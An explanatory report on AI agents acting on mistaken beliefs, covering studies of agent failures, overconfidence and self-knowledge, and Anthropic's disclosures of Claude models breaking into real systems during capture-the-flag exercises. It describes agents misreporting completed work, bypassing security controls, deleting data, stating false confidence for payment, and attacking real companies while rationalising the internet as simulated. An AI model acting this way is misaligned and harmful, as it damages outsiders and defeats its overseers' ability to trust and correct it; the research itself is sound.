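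What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of what it expected than what it says afterward, though still not conclusive. If Haiku mentioned a confirmation page only when someone asked, it could have been looking for an excuse, but if it wrote that it expected the page before it pressed the button, the expectation at least came first. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию*, Anthropic warns that a model's explanations of its actions are not enough to establish its motives reliably.

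### How often this happens

Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents destroy data or send things by mistake. The largest collection of complaints is in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study by Mittal, Neville and colleagues, led from Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech. They gathered 163,487 posts by 82,951 people, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models. Using GPT-5.1, they identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want. These posts described 6,623 separate failures.

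The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories based on what users saw the agent do, so none is called "false belief", but several fit the cases here.

| Category | What the agent did | Share of reported failures | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Replit's agent breaking the code freeze |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reported an action it had not carried out | 10.3% | Ash saying that the secret was gone |
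| Under-escalation | Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% | The PocketOS deletion |
| Environment misrepresentation | Misstated what existed or its condition | 3.2% | Gemini's missing folder |
| Tooling misrepresentation | Misstated what tools it had | 3.1% | Replit's agent on the rollback |
| Security circumvention | Bypassed a control to get unblocked | 1.3% | The PocketOS agent using a token it found |

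These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often tasks go wrong. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. The eight communities also lean heavily towards programming. When the researchers compared the classifier with human judgments, 95% of the labels it assigned were right, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

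Mittal and colleagues could not tell from Reddit how common each failure was, so they also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Of the 365 answers, 187 were yes. Thirteen of 17 participants had encountered an overconfident agent, but only 5 of 17 had known one to bypass a security control.

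Those groups are very small. Five out of 17 is 29%, but allowing only for chance, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 53%. Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering, and almost all used agents often. A yes also means that something happened at least once, so the answers are of little use for estimating the rate per task.

The survey shows that complaints are a poor guide to which failures people experience most often. Before seeing the scenarios, participants tried to recall a failure of their own, and only about half described a specific one. How often they recalled a type of failure had almost no correlation with how often they later recognised it in the scenarios. The same was true of how often it appeared on Reddit. The number of news stories about deleted databases is presumably no better a guide to how common such deletions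 are.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected the more serious failures, including under-escalation and false reports of completed work, to be harder to notice. They rated mistakes about tools among the least serious. That is reasonable when an agent says it can't send email and the user knows it can. But Lemkin could have lost his database to the same kind of mistake, because he heard it when he needed to know whether he could recover his data.

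Participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term measures they described. This seems optimistic for irreversible actions, since agents violating instructions is the second most common complaint in the Reddit data. One participant adopted a habit better suited to the problem after an agent changed more than it should have, reviewing the code changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary.

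### Checking the state of a system before acting

Gupta blamed his loss on the lack of a read-after-write check, in which a program confirms a change by reading back the result. Gemini could have listed the parent folder after trying to create the new one. The check is useful because it doesn't depend on the command's output, which Gemini had misread and could have misread again.

An agent can also check before acting and still get the wrong answer. Replit's agent, if its account is right, looked at the database and concluded that it was empty. A query can return nothing because there is no data, because the query is wrong, or because it was sent to the wrong database. Before running a destructive command, an agent should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes these cases, such as the name of the database it is connected to and the number of records that were there an hour earlier.

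Little research addresses these mistakes directly. Mittal and colleagues searched for papers, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of an active research field for each of their 23 categories. Only 20 of the 214 items they found dealt with agents that act on a user's behalf and are judged against what that user wanted. For agents that stick to a plan after events have made it wrong, the closest established work was aviation research on "plan continuation error" in pilots. The search relied partly on AI agents and certainly missed some work.

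An agent can make a mistake when something changes between a check and the action that depends on it, for example after it reads a file but before it acts on the contents. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Derek Lilienthal and Sanghyun Hong studied tasks where this could happen. They tried rewording the user's request, monitoring the system for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool call. Together, these measures reduced the share of completed runs with this weakness from 12% to 8%. Merging the calls shortened the interval between check and action by 95%. The modest overall improvement suggests that telling agents to be careful about stale information isn't enough.

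An agent that has the right evidence may still rely on something else. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with lessons that agents write for themselves after a task. Each of the 256 invented situations had two tools that did the same job. A log of past runs showed that one tool was clearly more reliable, and the log was long enough that one more failure would not change which tool was better. In the most relevant condition, a previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model saw the log, the result and the lesson before choosing a tool.

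Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. The lesson contained no observations beyond those in the log, so it led the models away from a better source they already had.

Some of those choices were defensible, because in half of the situations the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and a recent failure could have been a sign that the better tool was currently broken. The effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it did not. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and small or absent in five Claude and GPT models.

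Nakayashiki gave the models the log, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would look for it. The models also only named a tool without running it. The experiment does show a risk in letting agents work from their own notes. An agent that once had trouble with a backup command might record that backups don't work and repeat this to a user months later. The rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when the request for a lesson was the same after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

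Tool designers can make some checks unavoidable by making the agent's assumption part of the command. On Linux, a move fails if the destination's name ends in a slash and no such folder exists. A storage service could likewise require each deletion request to include the volume's environment. An agent that mistook a live volume for a staging one would write "staging", and the service would reject the request. This works even when the agent is completely confident and would answer yes to "Are you sure?"

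## Do models know what they can do?

Most systems have no safeguard that rejects an agent's mistaken commands, so they rely on the agent to recognize when it can't do a task and hand it over to a person. The agent needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its chances of success to do this. Researchers test this by asking a model how likely it is to complete a task and comparing the answer with the result. Most models predict far more success than they achieve.

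### Two ways a forecast can fail

Suppose a model estimates its chances of success on five tasks and then attempts them all. Its estimates may be too high on average, and they may also fail to separate the tasks it can do from those it can't.

| Task | Stated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Solved |
| B | 80% | Failed |
| C | 70% | Solved |
| D | 60% | Failed |
| E | 50% | Failed |

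The model predicts 70% on average and solves 40%, so its overconfidence is 30 percentage points. Researchers usually measure discriminatory power by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model can solve gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it can't, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(\hat p_{\text{solved}}>\hat p_{\text{failed}})+\tfrac12\Pr(\hat p_{\text{solved}}=\hat p_{\text{failed}})$$

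Pairing each of the two solved tasks with each of the three failed ones gives six pairs. The solved task has the higher estimate in five of them, all except C with B, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would eliminate the model's overconfidence and leave its AUROC at 0.83. Estimating 40% for every task would also eliminate the overconfidence, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 and the estimates would be useless for choosing between tasks. An operator who keeps records of past estimates and results can subtract the 30 points without the model's help, but this kind of correction can't make the estimates better at ranking tasks.

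### Predictions, contracts and software repairs

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured both qualities in models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model saw a task and, after a warning that a later failure would have serious consequences, estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt. In a separate run, it tried to solve the task. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't (an AUROC above 0.5).

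The next experiment attached money to the estimates. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. If the model's chance of success is $p$, accepting is worth

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 1=2p-1$$

so a model that wants to maximise its average profit should accept when $p$ is above 50%. Half of the contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

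$$\tfrac12 a-\tfrac12 b$$

A model that accepts every contract has both shares equal to 1 and earns nothing on average. Declining every contract also earns nothing. A model with perfect self-knowledge accepts only the solvable contracts and earns $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over the nine.

To get this even split, Barkan and colleagues collected 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used all $2^9=512$ possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They left out tasks that only some models could solve, so solvable and unsolvable tasks were probably easier to tell apart than they are in ordinary work.

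The models could see all their earlier contracts, including whether each solution was correct. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero.

The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones hardly changed. Being more selective can help a model that ranks tasks well but overestimates its chances on them. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of success on solvable tasks and 75% on unsolvable ones. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but because both estimates are above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it only accepted contracts above 80%, it would earn the full $0.50.

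Even at the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%, although it could not do half of the tasks. These models could see their own failures, unlike the deletion agent, whose records never contradicted its beliefs. The instructions also said that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". Models that became more careful may have been following this hint as much as learning from the results. The other models did not become more careful, even though they had the same hint.

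Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' choices made sense given their estimates. They grouped the decisions by the model's running profit, and for each group found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. They were also above 50%, which means that the models were averse to risk. At the threshold $p_T$, a rational agent with profit $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility $u$ satisfies

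$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

For a model with no profit so far and a threshold of 75%, the equation gives $u(-1)=-3$ if we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. Losing a dollar therefore counts three times as much as winning one.

The models kept to their thresholds consistently, which is good evidence for Barkan and colleagues' central result that the models made roughly rational decisions based on estimates that were too high. The agent in the imaginary security exercise made the same kind of mistake when it calculated correctly from a wrong probability. Barkan and colleagues also treat it as a sign of rationality that utility always rose with profit, but this isn't evidence of rationality because the equation guarantees it for any thresholds between 0 and 100%.

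The last experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, of which one failed to run. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But their estimates then gradually rose on the tasks they were failing too, and their AUROC ended up lower than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the rest. These results give operators little reason to expect an agent to realise partway through a task that it can't complete it.

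### Judging a finished piece of work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. One copy of a model did the repair. Before, during and after the work, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of a correct repair. The estimating copy could read files but not run the code.

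| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after reading the repair | Predicted when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini estimated a 77% success rate for its finished work, but the actual rate was 22%. That was the largest gap for finished work, though Gemini's estimate before starting, 99%, was further off. Reading the repair did not help the models tell good repairs from bad ones. All three had a slightly lower AUROC after reading it than before starting, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of such small differences. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before starting, for example, was 0.62, with a plausible range of 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a neat-looking repair draws attention away from how hard the task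 was.

A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much either. In 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, and they were right in only 13% of those tasks.

Telling the estimating copy to look for bugs lowered its confidence in every case. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct repairs and 12 points for faulty ones, much like the simple subtraction in the five-task example. This improved its calibration but not its ability to spot faults. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for faulty repairs than for correct ones, Gemini by 18 points versus 5 and Claude by 16 versus 8. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The copy told to look for bugs found that a later step would still drop the new field and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance.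 Looking for bugs roughly doubled the cost of each review, and the gains for Gemini and Claude could still be chance.

The estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected partway through the work differ from those of Barkan and colleagues. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, and three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated an average 17% chance of success, below the actual rate of 27%. Confidence fell about as much for successful repairs as for failed ones. The two studies used different models, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy that was reading the agent's record. Half-finished work may look worse to an outside reader.

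These models date from late 2025 or early 2026, but newer ones have the same trouble with finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on the same project. The agent handled each request in a new conversation and submitted its work when it thought it had finished. Hidden tests checked the work, but the agent never saw the results. On average, the agents left the project fully working in only 51% of chains.

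Small error rates add up in such chains. At a 5% failure rate, an agent would get through 20 requests without a failure only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of the time. The agents rarely found earlier mistakes, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

Cuadron and Gupta also had five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, judge whether finished code was correct. They were right 53% of the time. The models did not know who had written the code, so this tests their judgment more than their self-knowledge. But an agent relies on the same judgment when it decides that its own work is done. Telling the models only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

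### Is a stated confidence a belief?

All these studies treat the number a model writes as its actual expectation. Barkan and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the number predicts the model's decisions. But in the contract experiment, the model wrote the number and then its decision on the same line. It may have accepted a contract because it had just written 85%, or chosen that number to fit a decision it was already going to make.

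*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its readiness to act. Four non-reasoning models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Their confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence of this kind would agree with a model's actions even when it was a poor estimate of success, so the consistent thresholds in the contract experiment would be weaker evidence of belief.

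A model may also contain better information about whether it is right than it reports. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Signals inside such models do carry information about correctness, and the stated confidence is wrong partly because it doesn't reflect that information.

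A model may also give a number it knows to be false. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the game, a user can do a task herself for a net gain of 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to attempt it and receive 1 if it succeeds. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, delegating is worth $p-0.10$, so she should delegate when $p$ is above 60%. The agent's true chance is either 85% or 15%. It can report either figure, and gets paid whenever she delegates.

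Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user took every report to be honest, she would expect a task reported at 85% to fail 15% of the time, so she would blame a failure on bad luck and the agent could bluff without penalty.

gpt-oss-120b was then told its true chance of success on each task, which removed any doubt about what it knew. It still claimed an 85% chance on 56% of the tasks where it had just been told 15%. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, its average confidence outside the game was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. That gap of about 10 points doubled inside the game. Its confidence also became less informative, as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

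The prompt described the model as a "strategic" agent whose goal was payment and whose report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a model can distort its stated confidence to suit an incentive, but it doesn't show that models do this unprompted. A milder version could still arise in training if people prefer answers that sound sure.

Even an accurate belief may not lead to the right action. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, changed ordinary computer tasks so that nobody could complete them as asked. In one example, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also stopped, reported the right reason through the required procedure and avoided inventing a result in only 26 of those 54. In some of the other 28, its only failure may have been not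 following the reporting procedure, so the gap may overstate how often it knowingly carried on.

Chen and colleagues next used an automated search to rewrite the instructions and control code around the model. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the rate of full marks on the tasks used for tuning rose from 45% to 94%. But an agent can seem to know its limits just by giving up more often. In a similar test with retail customer service, the same kind of search did not improve results on new impossible tasks, and the share of feasible tasks the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%.

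Researchers could better test whether a model believes its stated confidence by comparing it with a choice the model makes in a separate session. In one session, they would ask how likely the model is to succeed at a task. In a fresh session, they would offer it the same task on a $1 contract, with the option of paying 50 cents for an outside check. A model that expects to succeed 95% of the time should decline the check, because failing would leave it $2 worse off than succeeding, and avoiding a 5% chance of that is worth at most 10 cents. A model that states 95% but regularly pays for the check either expects to fail more often than it said or strongly dislikes risk, and varying the payments would help distinguish the two.

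### Can a model report its own internal states?

A model's estimate of what it can do would deserve more trust if it came from something the model could detect inside itself. Introspection here means the ability to report an internal state accurately, where the state itself causes the report. A model that calls itself a language model because it was trained to say so is accurate but not introspecting.

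Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models at Anthropic, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. Nobody knows in advance what a model's internal state is, so Lindsey planted a known one. Lindsey first recorded the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activations recorded on a control text. The difference represents "all caps". Lindsey then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

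Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It said so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept to it. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this about 20% of the time, and other models less often. Lindsey warns that the other details in such a reply, such as a remark that the thought felt too intense, may be made up.

In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as its own. So a model explaining what it did earlier can sometimes draw on more than the transcript, but it can also be wrong about having intended something.

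Later work mostly accepts that models detect something but disputes what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection, and never reported one in 80 trials without any. But they often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and examines whether the model represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity and reports it. Lindsey's definition requires the model to represent its own state, and Lindsey says the experiments support this only indirectly.

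In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection, even though its middle layers showed clear signs of having detected one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

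External records may matter more for a model's practical self-knowledge than the ability to sense a disturbance in its activations, which does not tell it whether its code will pass a test. A language model has no internal clock, for example, so it has to work out from its records how long a job took. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how long a finished job had taken them. When the researchers removed the time information, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and almost twofold for Claude Fable 5.1. The agents also tended to predict longer run times than they needed, so they are not optimistic about themselves in every respect.

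### Does the problem shrink as models improve?

A model can become less overconfident without gaining self-knowledge. If it predicts a 90% chance of success on every task, it is overconfident by 60 points when it solves 30% of them and by only 5 when it solves 85%, but its predictions still don't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. To judge the trend, we also need to measure this ability, called discriminatory power, and to test newer models on tasks they still often fail.

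Barkan and colleagues found mixed evidence that more capable models judge their own abilities better. On the 1,140 coding tasks, stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident. They also tended to have a higher AUROC, which a higher success rate alone would not explain. But most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models, and neither of those families improved with capability. In the contract experiment, stronger models tended to learn more from experience, although Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. In the software repairs, the weakest of the ten models, GPT-4o, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially as it worked.

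*Blind Spots* (2026) compared two small models with a larger one on command-line tasks. Before starting, the larger model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 points, while Tmax-9B did so by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. These results favour the larger model, though part of its advantage may just reflect a higher success rate.

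No one seems to have repeated the contract experiment with the strongest models of 2026. The nearest evidence is from Cuadron and Gupta, who measured 53% accuracy when such models reviewed code. This result does not suggest that models' ability to recognise a finished job has improved as fast as their ability to do one.

Some failures are hard to foresee because they are inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a consistent part and a random part:

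$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier, on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions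 tended to be less consistent, a trend the researchers call noisy.

Randomness limits how well a model can predict whether it will succeed. Suppose a model would solve each of 100 tasks on 60% of its attempts. The best possible forecast is 60% for every task, which is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because successful and failed attempts get the same forecast. A low AUROC on hard tasks may therefore be partly due to chance. Researchers could check this by running each task many times and comparing its success rate with the forecast.

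Cuadron and Gupta ran each chain eight times. In their results, two current models with similar average success rates differed a lot in consistency. GPT-6 Astra completed a chain on 53% of attempts and GLM-5.3-Flash on 51%, but over eight attempts Astra completed 64% of the chains at least once and GLM-5.3-Flash 78%. Whether Astra succeeded depended more on which chain it was attempting, so in principle it could predict its own success better than GLM-5.3-Flash could.

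Overconfidence is a consistent error, so asking a model for the same estimate ten times and averaging the answers won't remove it. Averaging does help with random errors in the work itself, but Hägele and colleagues point out that this may be impractical when actions are irreversible. A company can have an agent write the same repair eight times and keep a version that passes its tests, but it can't have the agent delete a live database eight times and keep the best result.

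## Claude models that attacked real systems during simulated exercises

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers while working on security exercises that their instructions described as simulated. The company reported three of them on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also replaced its first explanation of the other three. The models were wrong about whose computers they were attacking, or about whether they had permission.

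### The exercises

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the participant has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a target machine. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs these exercises to learn what safeguards the model will need. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an outside company, Irregular, built all four exercises. In each one, the model was given a fictional scenario and a target, and could choose its own method.

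According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected to the internet without either company knowing. The prompt also didn't define which systems the model was authorised to attack. As Anthropic acknowledged in July, it put no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In each run, one copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. The models had their normal safety training, but the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products were off, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. There were seven runs, and in four of them Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

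| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Gained full control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Got into a company database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
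| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Entered one outside system and downloaded files | The model stopped by itself |

In July, Anthropic considered the access to the company database the most serious effect. By September it was most worried about Mythos 5, because of the model's behavior rather than the damage it had done. Mythos 5 had published its package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anyone could have installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that inspect new packages by installing them in protected environments.

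### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company, and it correctly concluded that the company's network was simulated. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it found a way onto the real internet, but it still believed the network it was using was simulated. By its 70th action, it had decided to publish a malicious package, expecting the fictional company to install it.

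At action 81, the model remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and "NOT okay". But it decided that the internet around it was probably simulated, and carried on. According to Anthropic, it decided this because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, and because the date on the systems was in 2026.

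Neither the date nor the unfamiliar certificate authorities were good evidence of a simulation. A real computer should show a later date than the model's training data, while a simulation might show the same date or an older one, so a later date is, if anything, slight evidence against a simulation. Certificate authorities can also change after training, and the ones Mythos 5 didn't recognise were genuine.

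The model then took about 1,300 actions trying to get its package onto PyPI. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried and failed to get money for one. It guessed that the simulation's payment service might have a button for faking a payment, since simulations often do. An exercise would hardly require any of this, and Anthropic wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realised the package was going onto the real PyPI.

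By this stage, the model could fit almost anything it saw into its belief that it was in a simulation. When it came across a number of real websites, it called them "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When the security companies' scanners began to run its package, it mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the right name

Opus 4.7 knew that the system it attacked was real. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the name. It then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live web application.

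The model wrote that the website was real. It counted 433 accounts, called them real users, and began to consider which might be the flag. It assumed that the company was in scope because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Opus 4.7's access to the site seemed significant because, according to the prompt, there was no internet access. If the network was sealed, whoever built the exercise must have included the site on purpose. But if the prompt was wrong, Opus 4.7 could reach any public website, and this one was nothing special. It could have checked by trying to open a few unrelated websites. Anthropic found that it almost never questioned its assumption or tried to test it.

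The company's database also had accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. To an agent arriving later, these accounts would suggest that the site did belong to an exercise. The earlier agents' mistake may therefore have made the same mistake look correct to later ones, much as the deletion agent's habits kept producing data that agreed with its model. Late in the run, Opus 4.7 did reason that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database as the flag.

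### The research model and the replica

The unreleased research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target because the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it.

While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it investigated whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens. Some results suggested it was, such as a certificate authority that exactly matched the genuine one. Others made the model suspicious: a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back faster than it thought possible. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, set to a future date.

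Testing can hardly refute the conclusion that the internet is simulated, because a perfect replica would give the same results. The model should have rejected it as implausible, since copying the whole internet for one exercise would be a huge task, while leaving a connection open by mistake is easy. Mythos 5 had taken unfamiliar certificates as a sign of a simulation, but the research model reached the same conclusion even after confirming that the certificates were genuine.

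It then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets for the flag. It mistook the computers near its old target for ones the organisers had set up for other competitors, and decided that they were in scope. That decision would have been doubtful even if the computers had been other competitors', since many such competitions forbid interfering with other participants. It tried to break into several of these systems and succeeded with one. More than 200 actions after the break-ins, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

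### The early Opus 4.6 that could not quit

The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model detected that the task was impossible and tried to end the session, but a configuration fault stopped the command from working. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports eight attempts to quit.

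The broken command explains why the model was still running, but not why it broke into someone else's computer. It could have used up its budget without attacking anything. It went ahead because it thought the machine it had found belonged to the exercise. It never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in about 1%, all close together, it considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party. In one of those passages it correctly thought the machines were probably not part of its challenge, but it attacked anyway.

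Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the model was "fundamentally confused about what is happening". That describes most of the run, though at one point the model had the right answer. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to quit, but it has also studied this one less closely.

### Real, permitted, or neither

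A break-in wrongs someone if the target is real and its owner has not agreed to the attack. The chance of this is

$$\Pr(\text{real})\times\Pr(\text{not authorised}\mid\text{real})$$

so a model can underestimate it by getting either factor wrong. Mythos 5 put the chance that its surroundings were real far too low. Opus 4.7 got that right and went wrong about authorisation. The research model was wrong about both, because it thought the internet was a replica and that other competitors' machines were fair game. The early Opus 4.6 didn't think its surroundings were simulated, but it thought that a stranger's machine belonged to the exercise.

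An agent that is certain a company is real and 95% sure it has agreed to take part still has a 5% chance of harming an outsider if it attacks, which is five times the limit in the earlier server example.

A list of permitted systems could have helped with all four models, because a model that keeps to such a list doesn't have to work out whether anything else is real. Clearer signs that the internet was real would not have helped with Opus 4.7, which already knew it was. Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. But a model might not have followed that statement, just as Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after being explicitly told not to.

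Kok Tin Gan, a co-founder of the security company NyxLab, argues that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when it meets the goal in ways they never intended to allow (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

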